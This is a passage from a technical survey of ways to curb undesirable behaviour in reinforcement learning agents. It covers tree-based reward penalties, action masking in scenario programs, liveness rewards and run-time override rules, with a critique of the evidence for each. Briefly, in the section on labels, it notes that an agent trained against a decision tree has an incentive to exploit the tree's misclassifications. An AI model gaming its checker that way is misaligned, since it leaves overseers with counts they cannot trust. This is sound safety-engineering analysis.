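The scenario penalty for Aurora subtracted a fixed amount. Carmel and Katz instead multiply or divide the reward *r* by a factor *m*:

$$r' = \begin{cases} m\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ r/m & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases} \qquad 0 < m \le 1$$

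With *m* = 0.5, a reward of +2 becomes +1 and a reward of −2 becomes −4. Smaller values of *m* penalise more heavily, and *m* = 1 leaves the reward unchanged.

| Original reward | With *m* = 0.5 | Loss | With *m* = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | 1 | +0.2 | 1.8 |
| +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 | +0.002 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.18 |
| −2 | −4 | 2 | −20 | 18 |

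Halving the reward has the same relative effect whatever the size of the rewards, so designers don't need to match the penalty to their scale, as they must with a fixed penalty.

The disadvantage is that the penalty almost vanishes when the reward is close to zero, as it would be for most of the wheeled robot's unwanted turns. A turn on the spot doesn't change the distance to the target, so its reward is −0.001. With *m* = 0.1 the reward would become −0.01, and the robot could make 100 such turns before they cancelled the reward of 1 for arriving. The penalty also can't exceed the reward when a flagged action's reward is positive, but it grows without limit as *m* shrinks when the reward is negative.

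Carmel and Katz call their choice of formula "quite arbitrary" and mention potential-based shaping as an alternative. Potential-based shaping would be a poor substitute because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A subtractive penalty or a separate cost would fit better.

Their printed training loop also contains a mistake. It computes the reward for the previous action but uses the tree to check the action the agent has just chosen, so a bad action would reduce the reward for the step before it. The software probably didn't work this way, since undesirable behaviour fell steeply, but that could still have happened if bad actions tended to come in long runs.

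### The grammar of features

A tree is only readable if its tests make sense to the reader. Carmel and Katz therefore let designers supply what they call a grammar, a set of functions that turn the raw state into features the tree may use. For Aurora, the grammar gives 70 features: single values from the ten most recent intervals, differences between nearby intervals, the signs of those differences, averages over two or three intervals, and the chosen action.

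To see how much the grammar matters, the researchers swapped the grammars of two other test systems, a traffic light controller and an agent that plays the game Snake. The traffic light tree had 10 levels and over 99% accuracy with its own grammar, but needed 20 levels to reach 98% with the Snake grammar, and they found that version harder to interpret. With the traffic grammar, the Snake tree first checked whether the average of two direction entries was zero, which was an indirect way to determine where the apple was.

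Choosing good features already narrows down where the fault might be. Someone with no idea what is wrong would have to guess which features to include, and the tree can't contain a feature that the grammar leaves out.

The labels for Aurora depended on both delay and lost packets, but every feature except the action came from the sending ratio (packets sent per packet acknowledged). Suppose Aurora sends 10% more than a link can carry. The queue grows and the delay rises, so Aurora should slow down. But the sending ratio is only about 1.1, which the tree treats as a sign of good conditions, so it would flag the slowdown as undesirable. Such cases must have been rare in the labelled data, since the tree classified over 99.5% of it correctly, but they could become more common once a retrained agent behaves differently.

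### Aurora, traffic lights and Snake

In the Aurora experiment, an action was undesirable if the agent lowered its sending rate even though delay was very low and almost no packets were lost.

The traffic agent controls an intersection with eight lanes. Each lane has ten segments, and the agent receives 80 yes-or-no inputs that show which segments contain cars. It chooses among four settings of the lights. An action is undesirable if it gives a green light to empty lanes while cars fill the two segments nearest the intersection in other lanes.

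The Snake agent steers a growing snake towards apples. It earns 10 points for an apple and 1 for moving closer to one, and loses 1 for moving away and 100 if the snake dies. An action is undesirable if the snake is heading towards an apple and turns off course with no obstacle nearby.

| | Aurora | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| Pairs labelled undesirable | about 11,000 | about 14,000 | about 3,500 |
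| Pairs labelled desirable | about 11,000 | about 82,000 | about 18,000 |
| Fall in undesirable behaviour | about 60% | about 89.4% | about 93% |
| Effect on reward | none, or an increase | increase | about 1.5% lower |
| Extra training time | up to 38% | about 11% per episode | about 1% |

The model counts include the unpenalised models, and there are three to five models for each value of *m*. In all three systems, smaller values of *m* generally led to less undesirable behaviour.

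The extra time for the traffic lights is more than 11%, because agents with a small *m* also needed 30 to 40 more iterations to converge, in runs of 100 iterations.

In Snake, a turn away from the apple gives a reward of −1, which becomes −10 at *m* = 0.1 and cancels the reward for eating one apple. Such a detour may sometimes help a long snake avoid its own tail, so this heavy penalty could explain the small loss of reward.

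Aurora kept about 40% of its undesirable behaviour. Carmel and Katz suggest that the behaviour was too common in the original agent to remove completely. Aurora may also have kept some of it because it was useful. A sender that has found the right rate must lower it about as often as it raises it, or the rate will drift upwards until packets are lost. The criterion counted conditions as good while the sending ratio stayed below 1.2, so up to 17% of packets could go unacknowledged. Many of Aurora's routine rate adjustments may fall within that range.

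The rule also conflicts with the one Yerushalmi and colleagues tried on the same controller. They penalised a third rate increase in a row to make Aurora less greedy, while Carmel and Katz penalised decreases to make it use more of the link. On a clear link, an agent that followed both rules could raise its rate twice and then only hold it. Carmel and Katz did not test how their retrained Aurora treats other senders, and an agent that slows down less readily could well treat them worse.

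### Labels that came from a known rule

The experiments leave the original objection largely unanswered, because Carmel and Katz could state what was wrong in all three cases. For Aurora, they looked for traces with very low delay and sending ratios below 1.2 in all ten intervals. A few lines of code could apply that criterion directly, and a scenario could penalise the same actions without any tree. Carmel and Katz also note that researchers who verified Aurora had already described the fault in 2021.

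A program probably applied the criteria, since a person taking five seconds per pair would need about 133 hours to label the 96,000 pairs for the traffic lights. A program labels consistently, but people make mistakes and change their minds, especially about faults they can't explain. A tree that fits the program's labels with 99% accuracy may therefore do much worse on people's labels.

The experiments do show that a tree can recover a rule from examples and that retraining with the tree reduces the behaviour. Both results are necessary for the method to work. A harder test would start with people who dislike what an agent does but can't say why, and check whether the retrained agent satisfies them. Carmel and Katz plan a double-blind trial of the labelling and of how people interpret the trees. The abstract of the conference version, *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based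 Software* (2024), still refers to three case studies and doesn't mention such a trial.

It is also unclear whether the undesirable actions after retraining were counted using the original criterion or the tree. If the original criterion was used, the lower counts are real reductions in the behaviour as Carmel and Katz defined it. But some of the improvement could come from actions that the tree misclassifies if the tree did the counting, because training against it gives the agent an incentive to find its errors.

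### What a reader learns from the trees

One path in the Aurora tree classifies any action that raises the rate as desirable. Another classifies an action as undesirable if the sending ratios in four particular intervals are below 1.195 and an average over three intervals is below 1.2. Carmel and Katz combine the two into a "general and rigorous specification" of the fault, but its thresholds are almost exactly the 1.2 they used to choose the examples.

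The path is also looser than the original criterion, which required low ratios in all ten intervals. The path omits four of them, so the tree could still flag a decrease despite heavy packet loss in one of those four. It works on the labelled data, presumably because neighbouring intervals tend to have similar values. An expert who compared the path with the criterion could spot and correct the gap, as the method is designed to allow, but the paper reports no case in which someone changed a tree after reading it.

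The traffic tree was too deep to read in full, so Carmel and Katz started with its top three levels. One path leads to "undesirable" if the east-to-west lane is empty, the north-to-south lane has cars near the intersection, and the agent does not give north-south traffic a green light. In Snake, the top three levels alone classified 94.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.92% for the full eight-level tree. These top levels mainly compare the snake's current direction with the chosen action, because an agent that keeps going straight never commits the fault.

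These paths are easy to understand, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the readers already knew the criteria, and no one has tested whether someone who had not seen them could work them out from the trees.

### The choice of comparison

Carmel and Katz did not compare their method with other ways of changing the reward, because they argued that their method can use any of them. They also left out most other safe-learning methods, because these need an exact description of the undesirable behaviour and aim to eliminate it completely, while their method lets users accept some of it in exchange for better performance.

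Neither reason for leaving out the safe-learning methods is convincing. The labelling criteria and the trees were both exact enough to serve as a description, and Carmel and Katz say other methods could use the trees. Constrained training also allows a trade-off through its violation limits. Corsi and colleagues' algorithm could have counted each flagged action as a violation, which would also have avoided the weakness near zero.

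The paper does compare its retrained agents with VIPER, a 2018 method that trains a decision tree to imitate a whole network because the tree is easier to verify. VIPER doesn't try to remove bad behaviour, so the retrained agents unsurprisingly showed less of it in both systems compared, the traffic lights and Snake. VIPER earned slightly more reward for the traffic lights and slightly less in Snake, although the paper's summary reports higher rewards for the retrained agents in both.

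Their trees were also smaller than VIPER's, with 511 nodes against 3,139 for the traffic lights and 211 against 241 in Snake. But a VIPER tree has to output an action for every state, while theirs only classify a given action as bad or not.

### Judgements from people who state no rule

More recent methods require less from people. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop the robot when a run becomes unsafe. The method uses these stops to build a warning system that flags a chosen share of future errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost function from comparisons between two runs and a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each run. When a label covers a whole run, the learning algorithm has to work out which step made the run unsafe, and *TraCeS* (2025) addresses this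 problem. Carmel and Katz had listed labelling whole runs as a future extension of their own method.

People can also add a reason to a comparison. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, showed real users pairs of short clips from a simulated driving game. The users chose the better clip and indicated whether safety was the reason. A reward model then learned to predict the choices. If the rewards in the two clips add up to *R*<sub>0</sub> and *R*<sub>1</sub>, the model predicts that a user prefers the first clip with probability

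$$p = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

In one setting, an ordinary preference between two clips has a target probability of 0.75, and a preference for safety reasons has a target of 1. Training meets the first target when the clips' rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference meets the second, so training keeps pushing the rewards further apart, and the agent learns to avoid unsafe behaviour more strongly than behaviour that is merely worse. Giving reasons improved the aspects of safety that users named, sometimes at the expense of performance or other aspects of safety. But the faults were driving on grass, hitting potholes and colliding with cars, which a designer could easily have written down.

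Language models can turn such judgements into readable code, though some uses still need a stated requirement. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes the cost function from a description that a person must supply. In Hazra and colleagues' driving task, people instead watch pairs of videos of about 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better driving and tick boxes for what was satisfactory or needs work. GPT-4 then rewrites the reward as a Python program, which designers can inspect much as they would a tree. The people never have to formulate a rule, although someone has to decide which boxes to offer.

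*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human viewer during training with a model that describes the agent's faults from videos. A language model uses these descriptions to revise the reward code. On three walking tasks, removing the video feedback from a version without access to earlier attempts reduced average accuracy from 10.7% to 1.9%. The videos therefore supply information that the training statistics lack.

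Some of these tasks had the same problem as Carmel and Katz's labels. The instruction for a trot, for example, specified which legs should move together. The better evidence comes from two vaguer tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to crawl like a crab or creep like a spider. People preferred the new method's results, even though some of the other methods scored higher on a measure of foot contact, so they were apparently responding to something that the written measure did not capture. The preference was modest, however, at 51% to 63% of comparisons across these two tasks and a canter.

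Models are less reliable as judges. A panel of three models rated one competing method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although the trot scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that such ratings alone can't establish that a robot moves correctly.

All these methods need a person or a model to identify the bad behaviour. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) look for faults that nobody has noticed. Their program extracts rules from a trained agent's choices, such as a Pac-Man agent's rule against moving north into a wall when there is no food to the north. A person supplies the symmetries of the task, and the program uses them to create matching rules for the other directions. It then forces the agent to follow these rules. If the reward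 rises significantly, the agent had failed to apply its own rule everywhere.

In 11 game and driving environments, between 5% and 16% of these tests revealed a weakness. The lowest figure is weak evidence, because at a significance threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of tests with no real effect would still appear to reveal one. In three of the five driving environments, randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than the symmetries did. The method also detects a weakness only when correcting it raises the reward, so it would miss a congestion controller that increases its reward by taking bandwidth from other senders.

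## Agents that choose only among the events the scenarios permit

Penalties and violation limits discourage an agent from breaking rules but still allow it to. Another approach is to make the scenario program the environment in which the agent learns. The scenarios request and block events, and the agent chooses the next event from those that are requested and not blocked. It can't choose a blocked event, so from the first step of training it obeys every rule that blocking can express. The agent must learn to meet the requirements that blocking can't enforce, mainly that something eventually happens.

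### From the program's state to a choice

In the Python library BPpy, each training step runs as follows.

1. All scenarios pause at their declarations. Their local variables, such as counters, become the network's input.
2. The program works out which events are requested and not blocked.
3. The network gives every event a score. A mask removes the events that are not permitted, and the agent picks one of the rest.
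4. The program carries out the event and continues its usual cycle. Designers can attach a reward to any declaration, and the agent learns from these rewards.

Because the network receives the scenarios' counters, it doesn't have the problem that Aurora had, whose reward depended on a counter it couldn't observe.

The third step is action masking. If *z<sub>e</sub>* is the score of event *e* and *A*(*s*) is the set of permitted events in state *s*, the agent picks *e* with probability

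$$\pi(e \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{e' \in A(s)} \exp(z_{e'})} & \text{if } e \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a network that controls a batter mixer scores dry mixture 2, wet mixture 1 and blueberries 0. Without a mask, it picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a scenario blocks dry mixture, the mask changes the probabilities to 0%, 73% and 27%, though the network's scores stay the same.

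### Rewards attached to scenarios

The idea dates from 2011, when Eitan and Harel's *Adaptive Behavioral Programming* added rewards to live sequence charts and to scenarios in Java. Designers could already specify what a program must and must not do, and rewards let them also specify what it should try to do.

One of the test programs controls a simulated robot that makes salad on a three-by-three grid. The robot earns a reward of 10 for serving a salad, and loses 1 for each move with an empty fuel tank and 1 for each step onto a wet square. Other scenarios keep it on the grid and make it wash the vegetables first. The designers could therefore either forbid an action or penalise it. The robot can never leave the grid, but it may cross a wet square if going around would reduce its reward more.

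The system had no neural network. It kept a table with the expected future reward of each permitted event in each state, and updated the table after every event. Such a table grows quickly, because a state of the program is a combination of the states of all its scenarios. Ten scenarios with four states each have about a million combinations. Eitan and Harel therefore gave each rewarded scenario its own table, and the program picked events according to the sum of their entries. They compared three versions:

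- With full learning, each table covered the states of all scenarios. The robot learned slowly and lost a lot of reward along the way.
- With egocentric learning, each table covered only its own scenario. This version did best for about the first 1,000 moves, but never learned to deliver salads properly.
- With perceptual learning, each table also covered the scenarios that had been observed to affect its own. This version learned the best policy, and learned it quickly.

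The advantage of the third version depends on how separate the scenarios are. In noughts and crosses, completing one winning line ends the scenarios for all the others, so each rewarded scenario depends on all the rest and perceptual learning amounts to full learning. The game still shows the appeal of the general arrangement, because scenarios enforce turns and stop players from reusing a square. The agent never has to learn the rules and can use all its training to learn strategy.

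Elyasaf, Sadon and colleagues (2019), in *Using Behavioural Programming with Solver, Context, and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network to control a player in a simplified robot football game. Yaacov (2021), in *Extending Behavioral Programming Towards Improved Software Engineering Practices*, describes the player in more detail. Without learning, the robot's speed depended on two distances from the ball, which the researchers found by trial and error. In the learning version, the network chooses between half and full speed, forwards or backwards, and whether to spin. Scenarios turn these choices into conditions on the motor commands, and a solver finds numbers that satisfy all the conditions. One scenario works out which way to spin, and another keeps the speed within its limits, whatever the network chooses.

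The network only had to learn to get hold of the ball. It received a reward of 1 for each step with the ball and a penalty of 0.01 for every other step. Elyasaf and colleagues report that the robot learned to follow their abstract instructions after a short training session, but Yaacov gives no success rate and writes that the method's contribution still needs to be demonstrated. The football player is best read as an example of how short the scenarios can be when a network fills in the details.

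### The pancake maker

Yaacov and colleagues tested the approach in 2025 on a program that mixes pancake batter. Two scenarios request *n* portions of dry mixture and *n* portions of wet mixture. Another tracks the batter's thickness, which rises by 1 with each dry portion and falls by 1 with each wet one. To protect the mixer, a scenario blocks any portion that would take the thickness outside the range from −*b* to *b*.

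The program also requests blueberries once. To keep them from bursting, one scenario blocks them until three quarters of the batter is in the bowl, and another blocks them while the thickness is zero or more. These rules work well separately but can combine badly, as they do in a small case with two portions of each mixture and *b* = 1.

| Order of portions | Thickness after each portion | Blueberries |
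|---|---|---|
| wet, dry, wet, dry | −1, 0, −1, 0 | possible after the third portion |
| dry, wet, wet, dry | 1, 0, −1, 0 | possible after the third portion |
| wet, dry, dry, wet | −1, 0, 1, 0 | never possible |
| dry, wet, dry, wet | 1, 0, 1, 0 | never possible |

Once all the portions are in, the thickness is always zero, so blueberries stay blocked. In the first two orders, the program can also lose its chance to add them by adding the last dry portion too soon. By a hand count, a program that picks at random among the permitted events has a three in eight chance of adding the blueberries.

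No block can express "add the blueberries eventually", so Yaacov and colleagues expressed it as a reward. The blueberry scenario gives −0.0001 on each step while its request is outstanding and 1 when the blueberries are added. In the largest test, with 500 portions of each mixture, a run has 1,000 portions and 1,000 changes of thickness. A run without blueberries therefore scores about −0.2, and a run with them scores at least 0.8. Before discounting, every run that meets the requirement scores higher than every run that doesn't, and runs that meet it earlier score slightly higher than those that meet it later.

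These numbers were much easier to choose than Aurora's penalty, because the pancake program has no other rewards that they must outweigh.

Yaacov and colleagues compared the learning agent with an exhaustive search through the program's states. Both had to find one sequence of events that satisfied all the requirements. The table gives the range of average results across four values of *b*, from 25 to 100, with ten repetitions each.

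| Portions of each mixture | Agent: time | Search: time | Agent: memory | Search: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17–19 s | 123–163 s | 1.79 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 300 | 16–20 s | 312–339 s | 1.79 GB | 0.08–0.09 GB |
| 400 | 16–18 s | 555–591 s | 1.79 GB | 0.11–0.12 GB |
| 500 | 15–19 s | 873–927 s | 1.79 GB | 0.15–0.16 GB |

The search time grows roughly with the square of *n*. The agent's time stays level because the program has the same variables at every size, only with larger values, so the network stays the same. If the trend holds at smaller sizes, the search would be faster than the agent below about 70 portions of each mixture. The search also uses far less memory throughout, and it can establish that no correct sequence exists, which a failed training run can't.

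The search times also make the task look harder than it is. A program that chooses between the two mixtures with equal probability has thin batter at the three-quarter mark in nearly half of its runs, and can then add the blueberries almost immediately. A few random runs should therefore find a correct sequence. A fixed order of preference (blueberries, then wet mixture, then dry mixture) would also find one. The paper reports no such baseline for the pancake maker, so the comparison shows that learning beats exhaustive search here, but not that the task requires learning.

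Yaacov and colleagues stopped training as soon as the agent produced a correct sequence, so the results don't measure reliability over many different runs. Repeating the same run would give the same result, since the finished agent always makes the same choice in the same state and the program has no outside input. A useful test would vary the conditions, such as whether a mixture is ready when the program needs it. Yaacov and colleagues argue against writing a fixed sequence by hand because a mixture might not be ready, but in their test both mixtures always are.

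Another of their programs does make the agent react to an opponent. In a game on a grid of bits, the agent flips a row or column to turn on as many bits as possible, while the opponent flips rows and columns at random. The learned strategy did as well as a greedy one on a three-by-three grid and better on larger grids, up to six by six. This is better evidence that an agent can learn to plan inside a scenario program, although the game has no requirement that something must eventually happen.

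### Which events keep a requirement achievable

For the pancake maker, the designers had to devise a suitable reward. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* offers a general method, based on the "must-finish" mark for states in which something required has yet to happen. To test how much the mark can express, Yaacov and colleagues took a standard collection of 55 patterns common in industrial specifications. They were able to write all 18 patterns with a liveness requirement, such as "*p* occurs after *q*", as short scenarios with the mark.

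The paper's main example is the level crossing with its three freight and three maintenance trains. Apart from the passenger trains, it has the same structure as the water tank example, with freight trains in place of hot water and maintenance trains in place of cold. The researchers first tried to fix its faults by adding scenarios by hand. One caused a deadlock, and another removed the faults but also ruled out event orders that satisfied every requirement.

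They then give two exact methods for selecting events. The first treats the program as a game on a graph of all its joint states. An algorithm finds the winning states, from which the program can still meet all its requirements, and the program then avoids any event that leads out of them. At the crossing, a maintenance train may come first, but the method excludes a second straight after it, because only one maintenance train would then remain to separate three freight trains. For the water tank, the method keeps all four complete orders and removes the four that stall.

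The second method turns the marks into a reward. With *L*(*s*) = 1 for a marked state and 0 for an unmarked one, a move from *s* to *s′* earns

$$R(s, e, s') = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } L(s) = 0 \text{ and } L(s') = 1 \\ +1 & \text{if } L(s) = 1 \text{ and } L(s') = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let *Q*\*(*s*, *e*) be the highest discounted future reward available after picking event *e* in state *s*. Let *C<sub>t</sub>* be the total reward, without discounting, that the program has earned before step *t*. At that step, it may pick any event *e* for which

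$$C_t + Q^*(s_t, e) > -1$$

The run starts in an unmarked state, so *C<sub>t</sub>* is −1 whenever the program is in a marked state and 0 otherwise. In a marked state, the condition reduces to *Q*\* > 0, which holds exactly when the program can still reach an unmarked state. Here are the values at the crossing for γ = 0.9, counting from when the freight scenario becomes marked.

| Trains so far | Next train | Quickest way to finish | *Q*\* | Permitted? |
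|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | freight | FMFMF | 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.66 | yes |
| none | maintenance | MFMFMF | 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59 | yes |
| M | freight | FMFMF | 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.66 | yes |
| M | maintenance | none | 0 | no |

Yaacov and colleagues prove that every live run satisfies the condition at every step. They also prove that if a run satisfies the condition at every step and its events are picked uniformly at random from those permitted, the run is live with probability 1.

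The second result covers only runs that can continue, and picking events one at a time doesn't always produce such a run. In an invented example, a program in an unmarked state can either idle forever, which is live, or take an event that leads to another unmarked state. From there, the only event leads to a marked state that the program can never leave. The condition forbids that last event, which has a value of −1, but permits the one before it, which has a value of −0.9. The program can therefore reach a state where its only event is forbidden and stall, although idling would have met every requirement. The graph method avoids this problem because it classifies the states before the run begins. The crossing avoids it too, since its freight scenario stays marked until the third train.

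Both methods need to explore every state. Yaacov and colleagues ran them on 20 random boards of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a box pushed into a corner may be permanently stuck. When all boxes had to be on targets at the same time, the graph method was slightly faster. When each box had its own requirement, the graph method slowed down, while the reward method took about as long as before. In the second version, though, the reward method added up the rewards for the separate boxes, a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover.

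### When a neural network replaces the exact method

For larger programs, Yaacov and colleagues trained a network with Maskable PPO, which is PPO with action masking, on an enlarged level crossing. The crossing had 50 to 300 trains per railway and up to four maintenance railways, and the rule allowed one to four freight trains before the next maintenance train. The programs had from about 3,000 to an estimated 11.6 billion states, far too many for the exact methods. In all 96 settings, the median time to reach a policy that satisfied the requirements was between 0.4 and 35 seconds.

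These times show that learning doesn't slow down as the number of states grows, at least on this problem. But a program that always chooses freight when it is permitted also solves all 96 settings, just as a preference for hot water kept the water tank from stalling. An untrained network may happen to choose this way, which would explain why some of the median times are below one second.

The move to a network keeps one of the exact methods' guarantees and loses the others.

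| Property | Graph method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| never selects a blocked event | guaranteed | guaranteed while the mask is in place |
| required events eventually happen | guaranteed if possible at all | not guaranteed |
| all acceptable runs stay possible | guaranteed | no, the trained policy produces only one run |
| reveals requirements that conflict | yes | no, since training may fail for other reasons |

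Yaacov's 2021 thesis gives the clearest figures on the second property. A red car must repeatedly cross a single-lane bridge while one to three blue cars cross in the other direction. A scenario stops the red car from entering when a blue car is already on the bridge, but if two cars enter from opposite ends at the same moment, both are stuck permanently. The blue cars start from random positions, so runs differ, and the thesis reports how many runs avoided getting stuck. The agents learned with deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network estimates the value of each event, or with one of two refinements of it.

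| Blue cars | Events in training | Random choice | DQN | Double DQN | DQN with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 67.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 million | 54.6% | 99.4% | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 10 million | 42.4% | 87.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

All three algorithms did much better than random choice. But with three blue cars, even the best algorithm left the red car stuck in about one run in eight, after a hundred times as much training as with one blue car. Yaacov attributes the failures to inaccurate value estimates.

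Small errors matter because safe and fatal events can have nearly the same value. With 300 freight trains and one maintenance train required between consecutive freight trains, finishing takes at least 599 events. At γ = 0.99, the best first event has a value of about 0.0025, while an event that makes finishing impossible has a value of 0. A network whose estimates are off by 0.003 can't reliably distinguish the two. Maskable PPO avoids this problem because it learns which event to pick instead of comparing values with a threshold, but no proof covers the policy it learns.

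The 2024 paper tested how well the selection rule tolerates errors by adding random noise to the values for the Sokoban boards. The rule was almost as accurate with the summed rewards of separate requirements as with a single requirement. This is mildly reassuring, but a network's errors may be concentrated in situations that were rare in training, and evenly spread noise doesn't reproduce that pattern.

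### Where the mask stops helping

A mask guarantees only that the agent obeys the scenarios, which may describe the world inaccurately. The pancake program tracks thickness with a counter instead of measuring it, and assumes that each dry portion adds exactly 1 and each wet portion removes exactly 1. If the dry portions were slightly too large, the real batter could become too thick for the mixer while the counter stayed within its limits. Eitan and Harel also noted that the best available policy improves as the scenarios describe more of the relevant circumstances, though it usually takes longer to learn.

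A mask also makes mistakes in the rules more serious. When the wheeled robot's rules forbid both turns in front of a wall, a mask would force it to drive into the wall. Designers who use masks therefore need to check that the scenarios always leave an acceptable event, for example with the searches for deadlocks described earlier. Those searches would miss the robot's problem, though, because moving forward is still permitted.

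The protection ends when the mask is removed, for reasons that follow from the masking formula. For a permitted event *e*, the logarithm of its probability is

$$\ln \pi(e \mid s) = z_e - \ln \sum_{e' \in A(s)} \exp(z_{e'})$$

PPO learns by adjusting the scores in this expression, which leaves out the scores of blocked events. Training in a state therefore doesn't directly change the score of an event that is blocked there, and the network may keep scoring that event highest, as in the example with dry mixture. Without the mask, the agent in that example would pick the blocked mixture two times out of three.

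The blocked event's score changes as the network learns from other states, because all the scores depend on shared weights, but this may raise a score that should be low. An agent that has learned to pour hot water whenever the rule allows could also give hot water a high score just after a hot portion, when the rule forbids it. A penalised agent has tried the forbidden action and lost reward for it, so it has at least some reason to avoid the action once the scenarios are removed. An agent trained with a mask needs its scenario program for as long as it is in use, or a separate test of how it behaves without one.

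## Override rules placed on a network after training

Override rules replace a trained network's forbidden actions at run time, without changing how it is trained. Like a mask, they require the scenario program for as long as the agent is in use. They are useful for correcting faults that people notice only after deployment, because a new rule takes effect as soon as someone adds it.

### The network as one scenario among others

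Engineers wrote override rules before anyone proposed using scenarios for them. DeepRM, a neural network that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, sometimes picks an empty job slot. Its developers added Python code that changes this choice to "pass", which starts no job. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) warns that such code becomes hard to follow as rules accumulate, and that it may be unclear which rule takes precedence when several apply. The paper proposes writing the rules as scenarios.

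Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨*P*, *Q*, *α*⟩, where *P* is a condition on the network's inputs, *Q* is a condition on its outputs, and *α* is the action to take when both hold. The network itself becomes a scenario.

1. A sensor scenario requests an input event that carries the latest observation.
2. The network's scenario, which was waiting for this event, requests all of the network's possible actions.
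3. The override scenarios, which were waiting for the same event, block the actions their rules forbid.
4. The program runs the actual network and triggers the highest-scoring action that no scenario blocks.

A scenario forces a particular action by blocking all the others. Katz's scenario for DeepRM blocks only the empty slots. It never blocks "pass", so the program always has an action available. Its behaviour differs slightly from that of the developers' code. If the network scores an empty slot highest and a waiting job second, the developers' code passes, while the scenario starts the waiting job.

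Katz's other rule is for Custard, a congestion controller that he credits to Jay and colleagues, who also developed Aurora. On a steady link, Custard may never try a higher rate and so never find spare capacity. When the network's inputs and output have stayed the same for ten rounds, the rule blocks that output once. Custard must then change its rate, but it could do so by slowing down. Katz gives code for both rules but reports no measurements of how either system performs with them.

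### Making Aurora give way

*Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) tests the approach on two systems. The first case study adds a "scavenger mode" to Aurora, in which a sender gives way to other traffic and takes the bandwidth back when that traffic subsides. One scenario monitors the link and signals when to yield and when to recover. Another lowers the sending rate straight to a fixed low value, in steps, or by exponential decay. A third restores the rate, either at once or through a gradual "slow start".

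The researchers compared the network's requested rate with the rate Aurora actually used, under the fixed low value and slow start. The two matched until the signal to yield, when the actual rate dropped. It climbed again after the signal to recover and kept switching as conditions changed. When Aurora shared a simulated link with a simple handwritten protocol, that protocol's throughput rose whenever Aurora yielded.

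This is more direct evidence of consideration for other senders than the finding by Yerushalmi and colleagues that an agent trained with a penalty made few rate increases. But it consists of plots with one competitor and includes no fairness index or averages over repeated runs. Ashrov and Katz also only speculate that the competitor gained because Aurora yielded.

The network receives no signal that the override is active. While the scenario holds the sending rate down, the network may detect little congestion and keep increasing the rate it requests. If each request is based on the previous request rather than the actual rate, the requested rate could soon be far above the actual one. Returning immediately to the network's output would then flood the link, so slow start looks safer.

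### A confidence threshold for the Turtlebot3

The second case study used the wheeled robot. Its network gives each of the three actions a probability, and the program draws one at random. If a scenario blocks that action, the program draws again.

Ashrov and Katz wrote two rules. *OverrideObstacleAhead* blocks forward moves when the front distance reading is below 0.22. *ConservativeAction* rejects any action whose probability is below a threshold. They added the second rule because they noticed that weaker agents, with success rates of about 50%, often collided after drawing an unlikely action.

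In their example, the probabilities are 0.2 for forward, 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right. A threshold of 0.25 would exclude forward, and repeated draws would then give left 62.5% of the time and right 37.5%. At 0.4, the robot would always turn left. At 0.6, no action would qualify, and the program would have to lower the threshold or stall. The most likely of three actions always has a probability of at least one third, so a threshold up to that value can't cause a stall by itself.

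Agents with success rates from 4% to 96% each ran through a maze from 100 random starting points, with and without *ConservativeAction*. The rule significantly reduced collisions, though it helped strong agents less. Success rates generally rose, and successful runs took fewer steps on average.

These results provide little evidence about enforcing a behavioural requirement, because the rule concerns the network's confidence, not what the robot must avoid. The rule mainly removes randomness, which an agent needs for exploration in training but not necessarily afterwards. Always taking the most likely action would be simpler, but Ashrov and Katz don't compare the rule with that approach. Less randomness may also make it harder for a robot to escape an endless loop of turns, and an average over successful runs would not show that. Ashrov and Katz report no separate results for *OverrideObstacleAhead*,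 which states an actual safety requirement.

### Scenarios that change an action

The same limitation of scenarios affected both case studies. A scenario that halves Aurora's rate depends on the rate the network has just chosen, but scenarios declare what they block before the program selects an event. Ashrov and Katz first worked around this with a "proxy" event. The override scenario waits for the network's choice, changes it, and requests a second event with the final rate. Every scenario that used the first event must now wait for the second, so designers have to edit existing scenarios, which the approach was meant to avoid. Every decision also passes through the override scenario, even when no rule applies.

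Their solution is a new kind of scenario, the modifier. At each step, it receives the requested events *R*(*q*) and the blocked events *B*(*q*) in the program's current state *q*, and its function *f* returns the event to trigger:

$$e = f\bigl(q,\ R(q),\ B(q)\bigr), \qquad e \notin B(q)$$

The modifier may return an event that no scenario requested, such as half the requested rate, but not a blocked event. An override rule becomes ⟨*P*, *Q*, *f*⟩, where *f* computes the replacement from the network's choice. With a modifier, one scenario both lowers and restores Aurora's rate.

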